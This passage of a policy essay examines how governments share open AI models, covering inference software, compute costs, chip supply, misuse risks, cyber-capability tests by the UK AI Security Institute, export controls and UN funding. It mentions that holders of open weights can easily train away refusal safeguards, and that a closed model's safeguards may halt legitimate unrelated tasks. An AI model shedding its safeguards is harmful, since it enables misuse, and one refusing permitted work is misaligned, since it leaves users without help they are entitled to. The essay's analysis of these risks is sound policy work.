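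Critics argue that free models create another kind of dependence. A country that builds its services on Qwen relies on Alibaba for improvements. Chinese models' answers also tend to match the Chinese government's position on subjects such as Taiwan, and American models reflect their developers' choices about which languages and opinions matter. Nobel and colleagues warn that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their power. If recipients stop training engineers because they can use someone else's model for free, they may be less able to build their own when that model is no longer free.

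A country that holds the weights can reduce this dependence by switching to another developer's models. AI Singapore, a government programme, has built its SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages on weights from Meta, Google and Alibaba at different times. It had to adapt each new base model, but could do so because it kept its own language data and staff.

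## Deployment software and the computing power it needs

A country that holds a model's weights can switch to another developer only if it can run the new model, which takes software and chips. In *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues describe the software behind one service for Apertus, the Swiss universities' open model. They work for Amazon's cloud business, Intel and Public AI, the non-profit project that offers Apertus to the public. When someone types a question, a login system checks who is asking and a gateway passes the question on. A filter blocks prohibited topics, an engine runs the model to produce the reply, and a database stores the conversation.

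Most services of this kind use four sorts of software:

- **Inference engines** load the weights and calculate replies. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, is built for servers with many users. SGLang does especially well when many requests begin with the same text, because it keeps the calculations for the shared part. llama.cpp runs smaller models on laptops and phones. All three are free.
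- **Chip-specific libraries** carry out the basic calculations as fast as a particular chip allows. Nvidia's cuDNN is an example.
- **Monitoring tools** record how quickly replies arrive, how busy the chips are and which requests fail.
- **Applications** are what people see, such as a chat page or an assistant for nurses.

Free software does not always work with a new model. Jourdan and colleagues report that vLLM and similar engines could not run Apertus until a few weeks before its release.

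### How an engine gets more from one chip

Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced vLLM in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*. Their example is a model with 13 billion parameters on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes each, the weights fill 26 gigabytes. About 12 gigabytes go to the cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that the chip doesn't have to calculate them again. In this model each token adds about 0.8 megabytes to the cache, so a conversation of 2,048 tokens needs about 1.6 gigabytes.

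**Batching.** To produce one token, the chip has to read all 26 gigabytes of weights. If it works on 20 requests together, the same reading yields 20 tokens. Older engines kept a batch together until its longest answer was complete, so short answers had to wait. Newer ones remove finished requests and add new ones after every token. Orca, which brought this method to language models in 2022, reached 36.9 times the throughput (tokens produced per second) of an Nvidia system at the same speed of response in its developers' tests. Those tests used a model of GPT-3's size, and the Nvidia system had much cruder batching, so a service that already batches well would gain far less.

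**Memory management.** Older engines also reserved cache space for the longest answer a request might produce, so only seven requests would fit in the example. Kwon and colleagues found that such engines used 20.4 to 38.2% of their cache memory for actual results. vLLM divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as an answer grows, much as an operating system manages a computer's memory. If conversations average 400 tokens, each needs about 0.32 gigabytes on average, and 37 fit instead of seven. vLLM achieved two to four times the throughput of the best earlier systems, including Orca, without slowing replies.

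**Lower precision.** An engine can also round the weights and store each in half a byte. The 13-billion-parameter model then takes 6.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for almost 100 average conversations. In 2022 a rounding method called GPTQ shrank a model with 175 billion parameters enough to fit on a single chip. At two bytes per weight, the model would have needed at least five 80-gigabyte chips. The rounded model also produced text about 3.25 times as fast. Rounding reduces accuracy, usually only a little at half a byte per weight and more below that.

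These gains overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. The figures for vLLM, for example, come from a comparison with systems that already batched requests. A chip's calculating speed also becomes the limit once its memory holds enough conversations. Still, an engine that doubles each chip's output can serve the same people with half the chips, and every country can download it at once. Governments can therefore relieve part of a chip shortage by sharing software.

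### The objection that weights are worth little alone

*If open source is to win, it must go public*, by Joshua Tan, Nicholas Vincent and their co-authors, raises the main objection, which is that model weights are "inert" for everyone except a small elite with the money, chips and engineers to use them. Someone has to adapt a model to local needs, connect it to other tools, keep it running and pay for chips as long as people use it. The paper compares AI to a library whose books are free but so numerous that readers can't find anything without a paid guide.

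The Swiss AI model Apertus supports part of this argument. By September 2026 it had been downloaded more than four million times, but its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* There are probably more, since users don't have to report them. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested the model in a search tool for citizens and found that one wrong answer about the city's population came partly from the search software, which had picked an outdated source.

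"Inert" is too strong a word for small models, however. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus runs on ordinary Intel server processors, which cloud companies rent out almost everywhere. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate its administrative documents. The objection is much stronger for a model with trillions of parameters.

Tan and his co-authors conclude that governments should pay for the running of models as well as their training, an approach they call public AI. Tan founded Public AI, so he has a stake in that conclusion. They answer five alternative views:

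- **The market already provides access.** Companies offer excellent models cheaply or for free. The reply is that users can't inspect these systems or stop a company from withdrawing them.
- **Open models will catch up if everyone is patient.** Private companies trained the open models that people use most. In May 2025 Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million monthly downloads, while OLMo 2 7B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, had 29,000.
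- **Commercial hosts already run open models.** They do, and often cheaply. Tan and his co-authors answer that licences and hosting terms can change.
- **Regulation is a better tool.** Rules can prevent harm, but they don't give anyone a working service.
- **Public projects are slow and prone to capture by special interests.** Tan and his co-authors concede the danger, and point to GPS and the Hubble telescope as public projects that succeeded.

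The answer about hosting is the least convincing. If a host raises its prices, users can move an open model to another host, which they can't do with a closed one. A public host would matter more for services that no company expects to make money from, such as those in languages with few speakers, or that a government wants to keep inside its borders.

Model weights are worth less to a rival that has too few chips to run them well, so a government has less reason to withhold them. Including computing power would make the offer more valuable, but computing power is scarce, so governments would again have to decide how to divide it.

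### A service for 10 million people

If a recipient served 10 million people who each used 10,000 tokens a day, counting both questions and answers, it would need to process 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.16 million a second. At $1 per million tokens, the service would cost $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year.

The German host Gosign's price page, *Apertus* (2026), listed the model's 70-billion-parameter version at €1.4375 per million tokens in October 2026. At that price the bill is about €52.5 million a year, or €5.25 per person. A government buying this much could probably negotiate a discount. Some open models are cheaper, but a low-priced host may not promise to keep the data in the country.

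Usage varies through the day, so the service has to be large enough for the busiest hour. If traffic in that hour is three times the average, the chips have to handle about 3.5 million tokens a second. In a 2024 round of the MLPerf benchmark, Nvidia reported up to 31,000 tokens a second from a server with eight H200 chips, running a model with 70 billion parameters. At that speed the country would need 112 servers. Real traffic is less uniform than a benchmark's, and at half the speed the country would need 224.

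Figures from the British-based cloud company CUDO Compute can be used to check this. The company says in *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives* that one server with eight H100 chips ran Apertus for 1,000 simultaneous sessions. If 2% of the population used the service at the busiest moment, 200,000 sessions would be open.

| Basis of the estimate | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
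| Benchmark speed | 112 | about 900 |
| Half the benchmark speed | 224 | about 1,800 |
| CUDO Compute's 1,000 sessions per server | 200 | 1,600 |
| Public AI's allocation for Apertus, scaled up | 1,000 | about 8,000 |

The last row comes from Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). The network set aside 115,000 chip-hours for September 2025, equal to about 160 chips running all month, and said this was roughly what a city the size of Geneva uses for consumer AI. Geneva has about 200,000 people, so a country of 10 million would need 50 times as much. This is the weakest of the estimates, because Public AI does not say how many tokens each person would use and because a launch needs spare capacity. It still suggests that a busy service may need several times as many chips as one would calculate from a benchmark.

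Buying 224 servers at $350,000 each would cost about $78 million. At about 10 kilowatts each, they would draw 2.2 megawatts at full load, before cooling. The government would also have to pay for engineers, a building and replacement servers after four or five years. Using a free engine that doubled the servers' output would save it the cost of buying another 224.

A small country would pay more per person, because even the first user of a large model needs a whole set of chips. World Summit AI's *Renting vs. owning intelligence* quotes a speaker who puts the minimum for running Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 at "around 70 to 100 grand every single month". At 100,000 a month, the cost per user is 10 with 10,000 users and 1,000 with 100 users. Cost per token depends mainly on how fully the hardware is used, according to Uptime Institute's *Where to deploy AI inference* (2026). In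 the example, traffic averages a third of the peak, so a service for one country alone pays for many idle chips.

### Who has chips, power and a connection

Countries differ greatly in how much computing power they have for AI. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the computing performance of the AI clusters it had identified was in the United States and 15% was in China. The same year, researchers at Oxford University found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

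Public chip programmes differ just as widely. Switzerland's supercomputing centre has nearly 11,000 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Sanders and Schneier (2026) in *Rewiring Democracy Now*. That is about 1,200 per million people. India's government pool has more than 38,000 chips, which users can rent for less than a dollar an hour, according to vkambati in *The Sovereign Inference Gap*. That is about 26 per million people. The essay's figures are approximate, and neither country's count includes privately owned chips. Wealthy countries can still depend on foreign suppliers. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's latest chip plan, said in November 2026 that Europe had no alternative to American chip design, according to Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia*.

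A data centre also needs steady electricity, and many people have none at home. International agencies estimated in 2025 that 666 million people lacked electricity in 2023, about 85% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries.

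For a text service, having a connection matters more than its speed. Ten thousand tokens of text take up about 40 kilobytes, far less than one photograph, so a slow mobile connection is enough. A country with few chips could therefore use a model on foreign servers, but it would then depend on them. Small models on phones avoid that dependence and need no connection, but they can do less.

Building more data centres would not solve everything. vkambati argues that the Indian programme pays for chips and models, but "almost no one" pays for the software and staff that turn them into a service. Each laboratory then either builds its own system and leaves chips idle, or rents a foreign platform because that is easier. The claim about idle chips is based on practitioners' experience, not audited data.

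### A shared service and its hosts

The Public AI Inference Utility, which serves Apertus outside Switzerland, is an attempt to share this work. Users reach it through one chat page or one API, and it sends each request to one of several server clusters that donors in different countries run with vLLM (Public AI, *About the Inference Utility*, 2025). When Apertus launched, the utility had 20 clusters in at least five countries. The hosts included Amazon, the Austrian cloud company Exoscale, CUDO Compute and public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia. The utility has offered Apertus 1.5 since July 2026, and its Intel servers have also run Spain's ALIA models and the European model EuroLLM.

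*Behind the scenes* (2026), Public AI's account of the launch, reports that Amazon's part of the service was three groups of eight chips in Zurich, worth about $124,000 in computing credits over three months. The team planned for about 2,500 simultaneous users, which works out at roughly $17 a month for each. Batching kept the chips 70 to 80% busy, and the credits lasted far longer than the team had expected.

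Three months of 24 chips is about 52,000 chip-hours, so Amazon's contribution was worth around $2.40 per chip-hour. At that rate, the 115,000 hours set aside across the whole network for September 2025 would be worth about $275,000. This is a rough estimate, because the hosts used different chips and some may have had spare capacity.

Hosts give up chip time that they could sell or use. Amazon got publicity in return, since every conversation its Zurich servers handled carried a line naming its cloud. A public computing centre gets less, and Public AI says such centres are not set up to run a public service day and night. A pool spanning several time zones could make hosting cheaper by using chips in Australia while researchers there sleep, though scientific jobs often run overnight too.

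The network's income is uncertain. Sanders and Schneier report that the non-profit Metagov runs it with grants from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation. Public AI plans to add advertising, subscriptions and contributions from governments. The hosts could exclude a government that relied on the service without paying.

### Software tied to one chip maker

Software can also lock users in to one maker's chips. A program written for Nvidia's libraries won't run on AMD or Intel chips without changes, and the fastest versions of many calculations appear on Nvidia chips first. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) describes how this affects even free engines such as vLLM, whose method of dividing the cache into blocks requires programmers to rewrite the core calculation for each library. The leading libraries for Nvidia's Hopper chips did not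 support the method when first released, and vLLM's own version of the calculation was up to 2.8 times slower than a standard one. Every change of chip therefore takes engineering time, and a small country that shares an engine with thousands of other users can leave most of that work to them.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The site had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. He said that Hugging Face's founder had approached him and that Nvidia could help make the site more reliable.

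Nvidia could gain an advantage without blocking anyone. Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face* summarises the argument of Tobias Mann of The Register, who expects any favouritism to take the form of better documentation, earlier compatibility, greater visibility or subsidised computing for Nvidia's own products. The site would remain formally open, but its users would drift towards Nvidia's chips. The team behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so Nvidia would also employ the main developers of an engine that many people use because it runs without expensive chips.

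Regulators may still intervene in Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned in November, and Colette Kress became Nvidia's interim chief executive. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, promised to keep fighting for open-source AI, Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports. In early December, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

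Governments can protect themselves against part of this risk cheaply. Copying a hundred models of one terabyte each to a public archive would cost about $9,000. Most inference engines have licences that allow anyone to continue developing them if the original team changes course. But an archive would not attract the developers who upload new models, and continuing an engine takes engineers who can make it fast on chips other than Nvidia's.

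## Misuse and security when a release cannot be withdrawn

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without the developer's consent, which makes weights easy to share but impossible to recall. If 1,000 people download a model and 999 delete it at the developer's request, the remaining copy is enough to supply everybody again. A public archive that protected free models against a change of policy at Hugging Face would also preserve any that turned out to be dangerous.

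### What a developer loses on release

A company that runs a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, close accounts and, as a last resort, switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, explains that a developer who releases the weights permanently loses these options.

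Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard stays with every copy because it is part of the weights. But further training can weaken it, and AISI writes that people who hold the weights can often undo it easily. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's own tests of recent open-weight models.

Makers of ordinary software fix a mistake by releasing a new version, which works because most users want the fix. A criminal who benefits from a model has no reason to replace his copy with a safer one. The developer can take the file off its website, but Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that this would have no practical effect because copies would remain online.

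### The case for holding some models back

The argument for restricting open release starts from the claim that a few models give attackers real help. The evidence is strongest for computer security. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen since it began testing. The AI governance researcher Kristy Loke and the computer scientist Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that researchers have also turned open models to harmful uses in biology, with little compute and varying levels of expertise. They don't say how much such a model would help someone without laboratory skills.

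The provider of an API can serve a hospital and refuse a known criminal, but both can download a publicly released model, as can people in every country. Loke and Casper note that 41% of the models people download from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, although China blocks the site.

Harm from a released model can cross borders. A developer in one country may publish a model that a criminal in a second country uses against a hospital in a third. The developer gains customers and prestige, but the hospital's country has no say in the release.

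The last step in the argument is that later defence does not undo the damage. Software companies can repair the flaws that a model finds, but they cannot make stolen medical records private again, and many hospitals and factories run old equipment that nobody updates. This step is weaker for computer security than for biology, because each repaired flaw makes every copy of the model a little less useful to attackers. Nobody can repair the human body against a new pathogen, and a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

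A developer that holds back a model can still release it later, but it can't withdraw a model once others have copied it, so uncertainty about harm is a reason to wait. In an invented example, releasing a model now instead of in six months brings extra benefits worth 3, but there is a 5% chance that release would cause harm worth 100, so the expected harm is 5. If six months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting gives up benefits worth 3 and avoids an expected harm of 5, so the developer should wait. If the chance of harm is only 2%, the expected harm is 2 and the developer should release the model now.

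### What a release adds to what attackers already have

Defenders of open release reply that this calculation counts too much harm. They argue that it should count only the marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what attackers could do anyway. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by 18 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, recommends this approach. The baseline for comparison might be a search engine, or the best model that anyone can already download.

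In the example, suppose there is an 80% chance that another developer will soon publish an equally capable model. Waiting then prevents only a fifth as much expected harm, 1 instead of 5. But the benefit of an early release also shrinks, because users could turn to the other model. If it too falls to a fifth, waiting forgoes a benefit of 0.6 and is still the better choice. An alternative therefore favours release only if it serves attackers better than it serves everyone else. This can happen, since a European hospital may be unwilling to depend on a Chinese model, while a criminal will use whichever model works best. Bateman and colleagues accordingly ask developers to assess marginal benefits as well as marginal risks.

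The choice of baseline can also hide a trend. If each of ten releases is slightly more dangerous than the one before, none adds much risk compared with its predecessor, yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. Comparing every release with the same early model avoids this, but then a model that is no more dangerous than ten others already online looks like a serious threat.

Open weights also help people defend computer systems. A bank's security team can search its own programs for flaws without sending the code to a supplier, and the supplier can't change or discontinue the model halfway through the job. AISI itself uses open weights for some of its safety research. Closed models can interrupt such work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, may mistake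 legitimate activity for misuse and stop a task, even one unrelated to security.

In 2024 Bateman and colleagues found no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. They called this judgement tentative, and models have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Their caution about closed models has held up better. A closed model is safer only if its provider monitors how people use it, and providers do so unevenly.

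### How far open models trail in cyber skills

AISI measured the marginal risk in cybersecurity by how long open models take to match closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst could attempt to those that need ten years' experience. It also used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

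| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results on short tasks | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has only a few simulated networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune them for the tests. The open models also cost less to run. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2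 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI warns that these tests do not support conclusions about other abilities, so the figure does not measure how far open models lag in biology or persuasion. It also does not show whether open models will repeat the jumps that closed models made in April.

Closed models have advanced again since those tests. OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI explained in August that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet this definition.

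If open-weight models trailed Astra by the same four to seven months, one would reach its level between January and April 2027. Governments would be unwise to assume they have years to prepare, and the maintainers of hospital and power-grid software have reason to look for flaws now. But the two findings don't establish that an open model will be at the Critical level by April 2027. AISI compared models on its own tests, while OpenAI applied its own definition, and the lag was measured on models that predate the April jump. In July, even the new Kimi K3 was well behind the leading Western models on cyber benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Neither finding is a reason to withhold a speech dataset, a weather model or a small model that translates official forms.

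### Ways to share less than the weights

Bateman and colleagues recommend "precautionary friction" for the most capable models. In staged release, a developer restricts access to a model at first, then widens it in steps. In structured access, the developer gives chosen outsiders a specific kind of access for a specific purpose. OpenAI combined the two with Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a broad release with stronger protections against harmful cyber use, and access to the most powerful cyber tools only for selected users. A national security team in Ghana that wanted those tools would have to persuade an American company, and perhaps the American government.

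Any service that the owner runs and monitors uses the owner's chips, so the sharing is rival again, and the owner or its government can end it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that complying meant disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic had released a newer Fable by December, but a foreign clinic that had built its records system on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model that evening.

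Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. The article reports that the episode made companies more interested in open models, and that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But the order came too late in June to explain most of that fall, and rising prices probably mattered more.

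A developer can instead release an older model. The risk is small if attackers can already download an equally good one, but then the benefit is small too. A model at the Critical level would be just as capable a year after its launch, so releasing it then would be safer only if defenders had used the year to repair their systems.

Narrow models avoid much of the problem. A program that recognises diseased cassava leaves can't be used to hack a bank. However, if a ministry adapts a large general model into an assistant for nurses, the assistant may look narrow but keep the general model's other skills, and anyone who receives its weights receives those skills too.

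The remaining option is to give defenders a head start. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which organisations with access to the best closed systems can find and fix their own weaknesses. A hospital that updates its software once a year would miss a window of four to seven months. Sharing repairs is safer than sharing the tool that found the flaws, and repairs can be copied as freely as models. Attackers can still study a repair to learn which flaw it fixes, then attack machines that have not been updated.

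| Course | Can the giver withdraw it? | Uses the giver's chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release of weights | No | No | Reaches attackers too |
| Staged access | Until the last stage | Yes, before the weights are out | Somebody has to choose who goes first |
| Monitored API | Yes, at any time | Yes | Recipients can lose it overnight |
| Older weights | No | No | Adds little if similar models are free |
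| Narrow weights | No | No | May keep the skills of a general model |
| Software repairs | No | No | Help only those who install them |

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes choosing among such options by rigorous risk assessment rather than ideology or commercial pressure. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press takes a similar position from a legal perspective. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues there is no reason to exempt their developers from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

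### Which weights the law controls

American export law has long generally allowed people to send a program or technical document abroad without a licence once it is freely available to the public. Courts have also been wary of licensing publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that its source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections.

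In January 2025 the Biden administration's rule on the spread of AI placed the first export control on model weights, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights because, in the Commerce Department's view, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. A company might therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them worldwide. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this gap. An article in Just Security responds to such criticism by arguing that controls on public models would be porous and would disrupt innovation.

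The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. By then it had turned to other means, including the June order to Anthropic. That order was an export control directive, so the Commerce Department treated access to a hosted model as an export, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Khawam argues that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of model weights once they publish them.

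The November rule applies this idea to computing power. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Commerce had previously advised that export law did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American export law now covers chips that a foreign company only rents, but it still does not cover files that anyone can download.

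American officials have considered further measures against Chinese open models. In July the White House reportedly preferred banning specific models to banning all of them. An industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) defends open weights as a foundation of American leadership in AI. The Decoder notes that most of the companies behind the letter have business interests in open models. It also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI, which signed the letter, and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models. A ban could keep a Chinese open model out of American companies and cloud services, but it could hardly keep people from running the model on private computers.

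The European Union regulates developers rather than exports. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Those who publish the weights under a free and open licence are exempt from much of this requirement, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Llama 4 would not qualify for the exemption because its licence puts conditions on companies with very large numbers of users.

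The European exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The larger of the first Apertus models has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly six calculations per weight for each token, its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. The European Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. For open weights, this could stop the official downloads but would not remove the copies people already have.

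In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring a licence to export the weights, source code or design of the largest and most capable models, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open releases might qualify for automatic approval. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal cautions in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that neither provision is law yet. A duty to register exports, including licences to use model weights, took effect on 16 October.

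| Rule | Models covered | Main duty | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025, now rescinded | Closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Licence to export the weights | Exempt |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | Presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Same duties |
| China's draft of October 2026 | At least 10²⁶ calculations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-10 ranking | Licence to export the core technology | Exempt once public; easier approval possible for new releases |

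Kimi K3, with about 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the Chinese size limit but is already public. A successor of the same size might need approval. The draft would not control access through an API or an app, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence. The easiest way for China to share its best models would then be through an API or an app, where it can cut off access.

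### Coordination between the United States and China

The United States and China can each excuse their own releases by pointing to the other's. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the world's users towards Chinese models. This applies the marginal-risk argument to countries, and it would be much weaker if both held back the same dangerous models at the same time. Few governments would need to agree, since Chinese and American companies make most of the leading open-weight models. But a capable developer in a third country, such as France's Mistral, could still release a dangerous model.

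Loke and Casper think open weights are an unusually promising subject for the US and Chinese governments to discuss. Both promote open models and would face a public backlash after a disaster involving one. American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups was on the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in 2026. Each side already tests open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has examined DeepSeek's, and a Chinese think tank with government links has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

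They propose to start without a treaty, through a technical working group that meets regularly to share concerns and good practice. If that went well, the two governments could agree on common standards for high-risk open models, and then on limits that neither side's open or closed models should cross. The withdrawn American rule and the Chinese draft happen to use the same figure, 10²⁶ calculations, so the two sides might at least agree on which models to discuss.

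Loke and Casper mainly argue that compliance is easy to check. Anyone can download an open model and test whether it meets a standard, so neither government has to trust the other or let inspectors into its laboratories. This is an advantage over closed models, but the check comes after the release, when nobody can withdraw a model that fails. To test the other's model before release, a government would need access to the weights, which it could then copy. A workable agreement would probably have each country test its own models before release and let the other check them afterward. A government that found a violation could stop cooperating, but the dangerous model would remain in circulation.

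Loke and Casper write that Chinese officials value open models partly because they weaken American chip controls, while American officials fear losing control of the software that open models run on. Either side could use safety standards against the other, for instance by writing one that only the other side's models fail.

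## What governments and international bodies have proposed

While American and Chinese officials discuss limits on the most dangerous open models, many other governments worry more about getting too little AI. The United Nations (UN) collected over 1,500 written submissions before its first global meeting on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, data, machines and institutions to use AI and make its own. Because the term covers datasets as well as chips and teachers, the ranking reveals little about which resources governments want most.

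Since 2024 the UN, China, the United States and India have each proposed ways to share AI resources. The proposals differ in who pays, whether the provider can later withdraw, and how much has been delivered.

### A United Nations fund without money

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding declaration of shared aims. They agreed to encourage partnerships that widen access to open models, open training data and compute, but did not set quantities or say who would pay. They also asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to suggest ways of financing capacity-building. He submitted a report in July 2025, and the UN's *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks the Compact, marks that step as completed because the members had committed only to a report.

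In that report, the UN (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Countries in the lowest tier have few trained staff, little structured data, and often unreliable electricity and internet connections. A Global Fund for AI would give each of them a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, together with a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. The UN estimates that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up one tier in two to four years.

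The plan covers both kinds of resource. The UN favours open models that local engineers can adapt, which avoids paying to develop new ones. It also suggests a public collection of working AI projects that other countries could repeat. These things cost little to copy, so most of the money would presumably go to machines, electricity and salaries. At the $3.65 per person per year worked out earlier, running a public chatbot for the roughly one billion people in the least developed countries would cost $3.65 billion a year, more than the whole fund.

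Governments and philanthropies would supply most of the money voluntarily. The UN also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher one. The UN based the idea on a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. Governments made passengers pay that charge, but the platforms could refuse to donate, as nearly all companies have done with the Cali Fund for genetic data.

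Only one of the UN's options, selling bonds backed by government pledges, would firmly bind the donors. Governments have financed vaccines this way, making legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years that the World Bank turned into bonds. Investors paid at once, and the donors' later payments repaid them. At 4% interest, a pledge of $10 million a year for 15 years would raise about $111 million immediately. The UN considers such bonds well suited to data centres. They may suit the buildings and power lines, but chips last four or five years, so donors would still be paying for them long after their owners had scrapped them. A speech dataset would be a better use of a long-term pledge, because it can stay useful for decades.

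The fund has moved slowly. A UN advisory body recommended it in September 2024. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres told leaders "Our target is $3 billion", which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to eTrade for all, a UN-backed trade website. In Shanghai in July, he said he would soon present recommendations, UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reports. By 23 November he had still only proposed the fund, according to *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency. The UN has made more progress with a network for exchanging expertise. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for it by July, and by November it had 27 centres in five regions. Governments nominate the centres, so the UN does not have to build them.

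### What the Geneva meeting decided

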